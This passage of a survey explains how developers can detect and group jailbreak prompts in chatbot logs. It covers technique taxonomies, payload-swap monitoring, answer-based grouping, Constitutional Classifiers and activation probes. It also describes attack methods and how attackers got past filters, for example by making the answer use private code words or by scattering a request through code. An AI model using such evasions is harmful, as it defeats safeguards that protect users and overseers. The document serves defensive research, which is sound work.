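Instead of letting a model invent names, a developer can give it a list. Giarrusso and colleagues drew one up for the Italian conversations they collected from students, with seven families of technique:

- role-play and fiction
- claims of special privileges
- persuasion
- overloading the model with complicated tasks
- encoding and other disguises
- giving the model conflicting goals
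- planting false premises or bad examples in the conversation

Most conversations needed more than one label. The counts imply an average of 1.9 families per conversation, excluding conversations with no technique or with ready-made automatic triggers.

These families are too broad to separate automated attacks, since paraphrase, ciphers, translation and optimised triggers can all fall under "encoding and other disguises". The first of the list's two finer levels has separate categories for rewriting, coded or translated text, and triggers.

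Giarrusso and colleagues then tested GPT-5 as a judge on 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. It recognised the jailbreak attempt in 65.9% of cases without the list and 78.0% with it. The list corrected its answer in 13 cases and made it wrong in two, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Every conversation was a jailbreak, so the test doesn't show whether the list also increased false alarms.

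GPT-5 was much worse at naming the technique. Without the list, its recall (the share of correct labels it found) was 0.22 for the seven families and 0.14 for the next level down. With the list, these rose to 0.26 and 0.20. The task was stricter than ordinary labelling because the model had to pick out techniques likely to make the chatbot comply in its next reply, without seeing that reply.

Even so, such low recall would be a serious problem for grouping. If two prompts share a technique and the judge has an independent 0.26 probability of finding it in each, it will find it in both only 7% of the time (0.26²). Consistent mistakes matter less, because a judge that always mislabels ship's-baker stories as persuasion still puts them in one group. Before relying on a judge, a developer should test how often it gives the same label to two prompts made by the same method, as well as how often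 the label is right.

Fang and colleagues avoid one source of confusion by giving every attack two independent labels. The first label is for how the attacker found the prompt. The attacker may write it in a single pass, draw many candidates and keep the best, refine it without querying the target model, or revise it in response to the target's replies. The second is for how the prompt disguises the request. It may rephrase the request, wrap it in a story or role, put it into a formal structure such as code, scramble it for the model to reconstruct, or combine these methods.

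A model that writes descriptions can usually identify how a prompt disguises its request from that prompt alone. But a single prompt isn't enough to determine whether a person or the thirtieth round of a PAIR search produced a story, because the finished prompts may look alike. The evidence of a search is in the account's earlier attempts, so a developer should label the account's history separately from the prompt. The developer would need only the disguise label to fix story-based jailbreaks, and would need the history label to limit repeated attempts.

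### When the description is wrong

A disguise that gets past a safety classifier may also mislead the describing model, especially a small one like Clio's. A description that mentions only an encoded message still lets the developer group the prompt by technique, but an invented meaning puts it in an unrelated group. The describing model should be able to label a prompt as unclear, so that a larger model can describe it instead. At the prices above, sending 1% of 100,000 conversations to Sonnet would cost about $5.

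When a prompt asks for a story, an accurate description can still put it in the wrong group. "The user asked for a scene about a ship's baker" is true, but it places the prompt among harmless requests for fiction. It would be more useful to describe the practical information a full answer would give the user. That would help less when the attacker splits a task into innocent-looking parts. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio may miss misuse spread across several requests or hidden behind a false account of the user's purpose.

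Describing models can also exaggerate the harm in a group. Anthropic warns in its appendix that cluster descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the model is instructed to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A group with an alarming name may consist mostly of ordinary conversations, so a reviewer should read some of the prompts before acting on the name.

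Short descriptions lose details that could connect prompts. Experts interviewed for *JailbreakHunter* found it hard to summarise a jailbreak briefly without leaving out something crucial. Clio's published instructions also exclude proper nouns, so the description would omit a character name that an attacker model keeps reusing. A developer should therefore keep the original text and run near-duplicate detection software on it too.

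An attacker who knows about the system could also add text meant to steer the description, such as a long harmless request after the real one. Asking the model to quote evidence from the prompt makes this easier to detect. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, GPT-4 had to supply an excerpt for each tactic, and a simple program can check that the excerpt occurs in the prompt. This would catch tactics the model made up, but not passages it quoted correctly and misunderstood.

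## Grouping by what the model answers

An attacker chooses every word of a prompt but has less control over the answer. If a sea story and a message in Morse code both get a chatbot to explain how long sourdough should rise, the two answers will probably contain similar information. Answers can also reveal attacks unlike any in a detector's training data, because a successful jailbreak has to produce something the chatbot would normally refuse to write.

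### Detectors that go out of date

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a detector that reads only prompts loses accuracy. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline, even without new human labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained its replacement on all the labels so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks, the same as one retrained on human labels, while the fixed detector caught 95.8%. But when the first batch of human labels covered only a week instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.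 At 0.3% it caught 97.3%, while the detector retrained on human labels still caught 99.8%.

The dataset makes retraining look easier than it would be against machine-written attacks. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks use 76 exploits from JailbreakChat. To imitate real use, the researchers drew ten exploits a day, favouring those with many votes or a fast-growing number of them, and gave each copy its own payload. An average exploit therefore appears about 39 times, and one that the detector learns one week has a good chance of appearing again the next. If an attack is completely new, the detector may label it harmless, and the next version will be trained on that wrong label.

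### Trying the exploit on other requests

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, for attacks the detector has never seen. It needs no training, because it tests what a prompt does to a model instead of its wording.

Suppose a developer forbids a chatbot to discuss ten subjects, including bread, cheese and wine, and a user pastes the ship's-baker script with a question about sourdough. If the chatbot refuses, the monitor ignores the prompt. If the chatbot answers, a language model separates the script from the question. The software puts ten other questions into the script, one on each forbidden subject, and counts how many the chatbot answers. A script that gets answers on at least five subjects is a universal jailbreak.

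Counting subjects matters because a model may ignore the new question. If the script mentions sourdough throughout, the model may explain sourdough all ten times. All ten answers break the rules but cover only one subject, so the prompt fails the test.

In the experiment, a small open model, Mistral 7B, answered the test prompts, and OpenAI's moderation tool judged which answers were harmful. GPT-4o-mini separated exploits from payloads with 95% accuracy. The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, which implies that about 85% of attempts produced a harmful answer.

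A harmful answer alone is poor evidence of a jailbreak. While building the dataset, the researchers gave ordinary WildChat prompts to Mistral and checked its answers with the same moderation tool, which flagged about 1,200 of them. Only 54 of the prompts behind those answers were jailbreaks. Some of the rest were harmful requests that Mistral answered without a jailbreak, and others were flagged only because the answer contained a word such as "wound". The swap test removes most of these cases, but it requires ten more answers from the test model each time.

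The separation step also helps with grouping. Once the payloads are removed, even a short shared exploit matches exactly, so the developer can group the exploits by wording and the payloads by goal. If separation errors are independent, the step will separate both prompts in a pair correctly about 90% of the time (0.95²).

### Attacks that neither method had seen

To test both methods on unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues generated 24 GCG suffixes and 32 AutoDAN ones, and combined each with 50 harmful requests. About three quarters of the resulting 2,800 prompts drew harmful answers. Among those, active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

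The researchers attribute the remaining misses to the separation step, which works poorly when part of a prompt is nonsense. That explains the GCG result better than the AutoDAN one, since AutoDAN's prompts are mostly readable. Some of the AutoDAN exploits may have been too weak to elicit five kinds of harmful answer.

All of these exploits were meant to work with any payload, which is the property the swap test measures. Suffixes fitted to a single request would do worse. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that their strongest suffixes worked on 20% to 60% of other requests. If each success produces a different kind of harm, the probability of passing the test is 0.83 for a suffix that works 60% of the time and 0.03 for one that works 20% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more of the weaker suffixes, and probably more plain harmful requests.

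Active monitoring works best alongside the detector. On the original dataset, 57% of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed had led the model to give harmful answers, and the monitor caught three quarters of those. An analyst could confirm the jailbreaks it caught and add them to the detector's training data.

### What the swap test misses

A prompt written for one request, as PAIR's are, fails the swap test even when it works on that request, because a question about wine makes little sense in a story about proving dough. A prompt that drew a harmful answer but failed with other payloads may be a single-purpose jailbreak, so developers should keep it on a separate list for review, along with the plain harmful requests that the model answered.

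A developer could also have a language model rewrite the story to suit each new payload, much as Peng and colleagues generated variants, and test the rewritten versions. This would measure whether the technique can be reused even if the exact text cannot. Piet and colleagues did not try this, and any success might be due more to the rewriting model's skill than to the original prompt.

Failed attempts never reach the test because they leave no harmful answer. Piet and colleagues accept this, reasoning that the model already resists those attacks and that a widely used exploit will soon succeed somewhere. This reasoning works for exploits that people share, but less well for automated searches, which may use each prompt once. About one in 17 of TAP's prompts to GPT-4o worked, so the monitor would ignore about 94% of the prompts. Failed prompts can also belong to an active family, as the near-misses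 in Tensor Trust did.

Ciphers and translation cause a different problem. If the original request was in Base64, the software has to encode the ten new payloads the same way, and the test model has to be able to read them, which small models such as Mistral 7B often can't do. A request that was only translated into Zulu has no exploit text to separate, so the software should test the language itself by translating all ten payloads into Zulu. Very long exploits also caused misses in the experiment, because they nearly filled Mistral's context window and left little room for an answer.

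### Comparing answers with one another

The swap test puts a prompt in a family only if its exploit is reusable. Comparing the answers directly groups prompts by goal, so it can also group single-purpose prompts. If the developer compares only answers that a classifier has judged harmful, this method also leaves out most people who asked about the same subject innocently.

Some evidence suggests that answers can be used to sort prompts by subject. *HarmChip* (2026), a study of requests about hardware security, pooled the answers for each of 240 combinations of model and subject and clustered them by their words and word pairs. The subjects divided into one group about code and algorithms and another about manufacturing and physical devices. The models divided into three groups according to how readily they complied. Pooling makes such patterns clearer than they would be in single answers,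 so the result only weakly supports grouping one-off prompts. The split between models is also a reason to compare answers from the same model.

A jailbreak can affect the answer's style. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared the embeddings of answers to plain requests and to jailbreaks. With one logic-based jailbreak, unsafe answers became more alike on every model tested, and safe and unsafe answers also moved closer together. The researchers concluded that jailbreaks reduce the variety of a model's wording. A developer who embeds raw answers might therefore group them by a shared style, such as pirate slang, instead of by topic.

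One way to ignore style is to compare the facts in each answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used this approach to grade jailbreaks in tests at Anthropic. For each forbidden question, they collected answers from a model without safeguards and had a language model turn them into a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain. A grading model then counted how many points a new answer covered. In one example, it graded a French answer against an English rubric.

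A rubric for the sourdough question might include the number of hours, the room temperature, the change in size and the option of leaving the dough in the fridge overnight. A developer could score each harmful answer against the rubrics for all the goals it already knows and assign the answer to the goal whose rubric it matches best. A sea story and a reply in Swahili could then end up in the same group despite sharing no words.

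However, long answers can score well on rubrics just because they are long. Anthropic's testers got high scores by making the model write long answers full of technical detail, much of it irrelevant. Such an answer might weakly match several goals without matching any of them well. The developer should probably group an answer only if its best match scores clearly higher than its second best.

Looking at many answers together could also reveal an attack that isn't visible in any single answer. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a whole batch of traffic differs from ordinary use. This is difficult mainly because harmless prompts heavily outnumber attacks. Restricting the batch to harmful answers would reduce that problem but would again leave out failed attacks.

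### Inferring the request from the answer

A new goal has no rubric yet, but a language model can often infer the request from the answer. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a second model reads only the answer and writes a request that could have produced it. The target model then receives this inferred request, and if it refuses, the defence withholds the original answer. The method works because the inferred request usually states the goal without the attacker's disguise.

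The researchers tested it on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks on the open model Vicuna 13B that failed with this defence and with one that paraphrases the incoming prompt.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing the prompt | Inferring the request from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8% | 84% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 4% | 30% | 96% |
| PAIR | 8% | 80% | 94% |
| PAIR, revising against the defence | 8% | 4% | 56% |

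These figures favour the defences, because an attack counted as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the highest rating for harm. Working from the answer still did better in every row. The large drop in the last row may matter less for grouping than for blocking. PAIR could adapt because it received the defence's refusals, but an attacker gets no feedback when a developer sorts logs afterwards.

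The inferred request can be vaguer than the attacker's goal. In one case, the original request was for a plan to steal from a charity. PAIR turned it into a story about a heist from an unnamed target, and the model supplied a plan. The request inferred from that answer was to steal from a high-value target, which describes the answer fairly but would place the prompt in a broad group about theft. Reading the prompt as well would not have recovered the charity, because PAIR's version no longer mentioned it.

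A wrong guess can also create a harmful goal where there was none, particularly because Wang and colleagues told the second model to choose the most harmful request that fitted. They added a check on the guess. For an inferred request q and the first N tokens of the actual answer, a₁ to a_N, it computes

l = (1/N) Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the target model gives each token. The defence ignores the guess if l is below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token (e⁻²). On harmless prompts, the average quality of Vicuna's answers was 6.80 out of 10 with no defence, 6.11 with the defence but no check, and 6.34 with both. A developer could use the same check before grouping, and should ask for the most likely request instead of the most harmful one.

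Earlier research on recovering prompts from answers mostly aimed at the prompt's meaning, which is enough for grouping by goal. *PTP* (2026) describes a method for recovering nearly the exact wording, and notes that many prompts can lead to similar answers, so an answer doesn't determine its prompt. This helps with grouping, because the developer wants to put prompts that lead to the same answer together. The answer must contain enough information, though. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) recovered prompts from as few as five outputs but did less well when the outputs were minimal, such as drawings made of keyboard characters.

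Refusals sometimes contain the request as well. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes judging a jailbreak by whether a model can reconstruct the request from the answer, and identifies refusals as a source of error. "I can't tell you how long sourdough should rise" reveals the question without answering it, so a careless judge could count it as a success. Such a refusal is useful for grouping because it shows what a failed attempt was asking for. Wang and colleagues replaced every refusal with a fixed message to avoid giving attackers useful information. A developer who does the same would need to keep the model's original reply in the log to use it for grouping.

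### Classifiers on prompts and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block jailbreaks by checking both the prompt and the answer. The constitution is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model uses it to generate training examples, which other models paraphrase, translate and disguise.

In the original system, one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the chatbot if the estimate is too high. Sharma and colleagues tested both classifiers on a sample of prompts from human attackers. A model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. The prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The answer classifier stopped about three quarters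 of the harmful answers that the prompt classifier would have let through.

Stopping an answer early leaves less text to group by. If the classifier cuts off the sourdough answer after "First, feed your starter", the developer can tell the subject from the logged answer but not which question the user asked. The developer could have a model infer the request from both the prompt and the unfinished answer.

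The most successful attackers often made the request look innocent, for example by replacing the name of a dangerous substance with a general term. The answer might then contain correct laboratory technique without naming anything forbidden, so comparing answers would group it with answers to ordinary chemistry questions.

### When the answer is also in disguise

An attacker can ask the chatbot to reply in code. If the reply is in Base64 or another standard code, software can decode it just as it would a prompt. Sharma and colleagues had a language model convert such answers into plain English before grading them. But an answer in a private code may make sense only alongside the prompt.

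Suppose a user tells the chatbot to call dough "the castle" and the oven "the beach", and then asks about sourdough. The chatbot replies, "Leave the castle in a warm place for four hours, then take it to the beach." A classifier that reads only the answer would find nothing to flag, and an embedding model would place the answer near text about family holidays. A model asked to infer the request would probably guess that it was about sandcastles, and the probability check might accept that guess.

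*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used this weakness against Anthropic's earlier system. Some had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, or answer in riddles and metaphors. Others got past the prompt classifier by scattering the pieces of a request through a long block of code and telling the model to reassemble them.

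The new system replaces the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer in the context of the prompt. It can take into account that the user defined "the castle" as dough. It can also detect a scattered request, because the model often combines the pieces as it begins to reply.

Human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. A weakness counted as serious if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions. The exchange classifier's rate was about half the older system's, but with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The universal attacks, which got the model to answer all eight questions, are slightly more informative. The four on the older system took an average of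 27 hours' work, while the only one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The equivalent step for grouping is to give the describing model the whole exchange and ask it to write out the answer in plain words. An answer written out as "Let the dough rise somewhere warm for four hours, then bake it" can go in the sourdough group. The exchange must include any earlier turns that defined the code.

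Disguising the answer can make it much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Such errors would make answers to the same question less alike, so the most heavily disguised answers may be the hardest to group even after decoding. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

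### Which attacks each kind of filter catches

Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that most jailbreak studies have tested models without the filters used in practice. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared filters on prompts with filters on answers. They report how often each attack succeeded despite a filter, not the share of attacks the filter detected. One classifier, WildGuard, filtered both prompts and answers. It read only the prompt when filtering prompts, and the prompt and answer together when filtering answers.

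The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that GPT-3.5 answered at least once. The number of attempts per request ranged from 5 to 80 depending on the attack, so the columns are easier to compare than the rows.

| Attack | How it disguises the request | No filter | WildGuard on prompts | WildGuard on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Fixed template and optimised suffix | 100% | 0% | 12% |
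| DSN | Optimised suffixes | 94% | 3% | 20% |
| Refusal suppression | Fixed instructions about how to reply | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| SequentialBreak | Fixed template that surrounds the request with other material | 100% | 26% | 60% |
| ReNeLLM | An attacker model rewrites the request and puts it in a scenario | 95% | 72% | 35% |

The prompt filter did better on the four attacks that reuse templates or suffixes, which near-duplicate or substring matching could often group anyway. The answer filter did better on ReNeLLM, the only attack here in which a model rewrites each request. Other filters gave a similar result. Across GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, ReNeLLM still succeeded 35% to 42% of the time against three of the four answer filters, compared with 60% to 96% against the four prompt filters. The fourth answer filter barely affected its success rate.

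Luo and Han also tried combinations of filters on newer models. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ReNeLLM succeeded on 92% of requests without filters, 57% with two prompt filters, and 6% with two prompt filters and two answer filters. The larger combination also refused 7.2% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, compared with 1.2% for the smaller one. The two combinations used different prompt filters, so the answer filters may not explain all of either difference.

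A developer looking for machine-written one-off prompts could therefore start with those that passed the prompt filter but got an answer that the answer filter flagged. It is unclear how many TAP prompts or translated requests this would find, because Luo and Han tested those two attacks only on models without filters.

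## Grouping by the model's internal activations

A chatbot that usefully answers a question in Morse code has processed its meaning, so the model's activations should contain some information about the decoded question before the reply starts. A developer who could read that information might be able to group disguised prompts without decoding or translating them.

The trace would be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers usually take the list for the last token, because the model computes it from the whole prompt. A developer can compare these lists with cosine similarity or group them with k-means, as with embeddings. But the lists come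 from the model under attack, which may be able to process ciphers and languages that an embedding model can't.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + c)),

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the sum of their products, and c is a constant. Training adjusts w and c until p is close to 1 for one kind of prompt and close to 0 for the other. The weights define a direction among the activations, and the probe measures how far along it a prompt lies.

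### Predicting which jailbreaks work

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, which presumably include the 300 plain requests. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the prompts, and another model judged which answers were harmful. The main probes used the last token's activations, averaged over all layers, and half of their examples were successful jailbreaks.

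When the test prompts used the same methods as the training prompts, the probes were over 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning did the probes do consistently better. Small neural networks transferred no more reliably than the simple probes.

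Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods succeed through different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature. Some results also depend on few successful jailbreaks. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best method worked on 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42, and the median method worked on only six.

The probes may have done well on familiar methods partly by identifying the method and predicting its usual result. Success rates varied widely: on the Mistral model, for example, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best over 90%. A probe that relied on these differences would have little basis for predicting whether a new method would work. If the probes did identify methods, the activations would reveal the technique, which would help with grouping. But this is probably not the whole explanation, since the researchers could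 make the models comply more or less often by shifting their activations as the probes indicated. A more direct test would be to cluster the activations without labels and check whether each method's 300 prompts end up together.

### What different jailbreaks have in common

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, came closer to that test. They gave four older open models 352 harmful requests, both plain and in 25 kinds of jailbreak. For each pair, they subtracted one set of activations from the other:

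Δa = a(jailbroken) − a(plain).

Both versions make the same request, so the subtraction should remove much of the goal and leave the effect of the technique. When the researchers plotted the differences for the jailbreaks that worked best, prompts that used the same kind of jailbreak clustered together.

Most of these jailbreaks add the same text to every request, so near-duplicate detection software could have found many of the same groups. But the prompts from GCG, the search method that produces gibberish suffixes, also formed a cluster, even though each had its own suffix. This is good evidence that activations can group prompts by technique when the added text differs. However, the cluster would probably include GCG prompts from any attacker, not just one.

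Ball and colleagues also found similarities between the techniques. They averaged the differences for each kind of jailbreak into one vector, and the cosine similarity between these vectors was mostly 0.4 to 0.6. Subtracting any one vector while the model answered stopped most jailbreaks of the other kinds. Among prompts that had all worked before, the average success rate fell below 14% whichever vector was subtracted, compared with 57% to 71% when a random vector of the same size was subtracted.

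These results are compatible with those of Kirch and colleagues if each technique has both a shared effect and an effect of its own. Suppose the vector for technique i is s + uᵢ, where s is the same for every technique and the uᵢ are at right angles to s and to one another. If s and every uᵢ are equally long, the cosine between any two techniques' vectors is |s|²/(|s|² + |u|²), or 0.5, the middle of the range Ball and colleagues found. A defence can use s to block jailbreaks, but a developer who wants to sort them needs the uᵢ, which can be approximated by subtracting the average of all the vectors from each one.

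One practical problem is that a log contains only the disguised request. A language model could write out the plain version, as GPT-4 did in *WildTeaming at Scale*, and the developer could run both versions through the chatbot. This should work best when the payload is separate from the exploit. Ball and colleagues did not test PAIR, whose stories often absorb the payload, and they left out Base64.

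### Detecting attacks and sorting them

A detector that flags jailbreaks very well can still be useless for grouping them. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a detector that gives each prompt a single score based on a small model's embeddings. Six families of attack, including role-play and fill-in-the-blank templates, had almost the same distribution of scores. The score reflects something that all harmful prompts share, so it can flag them but can't separate one family from another. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) similarly reports that activations separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in eight models, but two prompts on the same side of that boundary may have nothing else in common.

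Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, looked for both kinds of direction. They found a "toxic" direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction for each method by comparing that method's jailbreaks with plain harmful requests. They then listed the words in the model's vocabulary that aligned best with each direction. The table shows some of the results for one layer of Mistral 7B.

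| Attack | Words that set it apart from harmless prompts | Words that set it apart from plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | caution, warning, disclaimer | yes, sure, Subject |
| AutoDAN | character, persona, caution | character, persona, imagined |
| GCG | caution, warning, disclaimer | CHANT, Subject, plaat |
| Translation into Zulu | translate, sorry, Translation | CHANT, translate, translated |
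| Base64 | decode, base, received | decode, interpretation, received |

Plain harmful requests also produced "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer", so the middle column does little to distinguish PAIR from GCG. The right-hand column is better for grouping by technique, although "sure" also appeared for two other attacks in the study. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model recognises harm even in disguised requests. Their evidence is weaker for Zulu and Base64, where most of the words describe the disguise.

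The JBShield detector flags a prompt only if the model's activations match both a toxic direction and a jailbreak direction. With 30 examples of each attack, it achieved an average F1 score of 0.94 across nine attacks and five models. On Mistral 7B, ten examples gave 99% accuracy on Zulu and Base64. For PAIR, accuracy was 55% with ten examples and 84% with 30. A developer with a single PAIR prompt could try generating the other examples, as Peng and colleagues did for their classifiers, but the direction might then reflect the writing style of the model that generated them.

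The groups are less clear without examples or a plain version for comparison. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted the activations of seven attack families in Llama 3.1 8B. The families differed in location and spread, but some overlapped with harmless prompts. The researchers caution that such plots can't show whether the families share a direction in the full set of activations. *SALLIE* (2026) reports substantial overlap between text attacks and harmless text in three models, and the best layers for detection differed between models.

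### When attackers aim at the detector

In JBShield's original evaluation, no GCG attack adapted to evade it succeeded on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) repeated the test with attackers who had full access to the model and the detector. These attacks succeeded up to 53.4% of the time, and up to 64.1% after the researchers recalibrated JBShield with a different number of examples.

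They also built a new detector, based on the refusal direction. To find this direction, researchers subtract a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The detector measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes how unusual those numbers are for a reference group:

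d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the group's average, and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more if the group rarely varies in that way. The detector does this for a harmless group and a plainly harmful group, and keeps the smaller distance.

The median distance was 2.7 for harmless prompts, 2.7 for harmful ones and 7.1 for the adapted GCG prompts, which belonged to neither group. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector caught all 164 adapted prompts. Attackers who then targeted the new detector succeeded at most 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. This is a large improvement, but the results cover only one model and one type of attack.

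The researchers also ran both detectors on 50 prompts from each of nine standard attacks. The table gives the detection accuracy for five of these attacks.

| Attack | JBShield | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |

JBShield had an advantage because it used examples of each attack, while the new detector used none. Derya and Sunar attribute the poor result on PAIR to PAIR's natural wording, which produces activations close to those of harmless prompts. Machine-written stories may therefore be hard to group by activations as well as by wording.

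The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 may overstate the detector's ability. Its reference groups contained only ordinary prompts, so it might flag any Zulu or Base64 prompt, including a harmless one. Like perplexity, the distance can't sort flagged prompts into groups.

### Harmful requests in different languages

The refusal direction is similar in many languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. The directions for the different languages were roughly parallel, and removing the English one from a model's activations made the model comply more often in the other languages too.

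However, harmful and harmless prompts were harder to separate outside English. The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to other prompts in the same group and b is the average distance to prompts in the other group. An average score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and one near 0 means they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Successful attacks, meaning harmful prompts that the model answered, were the hardest to classify because they lay between the two groups.

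Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir and tested them on Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Harmful prompts the model did not refuse | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one at layer 30, where the researchers extracted both. The Bashkir direction matched the English one best at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at around layers 20 to 25. A developer who checks the same layer for every language could miss these similarities. As with Ifebi and colleagues' figures, the model may have misunderstood some of the prompts it did not refuse.

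Even a direction that worked in every language would only separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It could flag all 60 translated copies of the script in the earlier example, but also every unrelated harmful request. To group the copies by goal, a request and its translation must have similar activations. A developer could check this with the sentence-retrieval test used for multilingual embeddings. Encoded prompts would also need the earlier check for length.

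### Who can use activations, and for how long

Only those who run a model can read its activations. A company that pays for access to another firm's chatbot normally receives only text. It could run its logged prompts through an open model instead, but if that model can't decode a cipher, its activations will contain little information about the attacker's goal. Storage is a minor problem for the developer. At two bytes per number, the last-token activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B take about 8 gigabytes for a million prompts, and those from all 32 layers take about 260 gigabytes.

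Replacing the model is more disruptive because the old probes and directions will usually stop working. The new model's activation vectors may have a different length, and even if they don't, the same position may not represent the same thing. The developer can run the old prompts through the new model and group them again, but the groups may differ.

How differently two models' activations group the same prompts may depend on how similar the models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. They then measured how alike two models were by the Jaccard similarity of the models' sets of neighbour pairs.

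The researchers also gave every model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other, especially among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some dissimilar pairs were also vulnerable to the same prompts. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them. This suggests that jailbreaks exploit a weakness in how models represent text, and that similar models share it.

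Before retiring a model, a developer could use the same measure to check how many of each flagged prompt's nearest neighbours stay the same in its replacement. The check should use jailbreaks from the log, because Angell and colleagues measured similarity only on harmless prompts, and two models that group those prompts similarly may still group jailbreaks differently.
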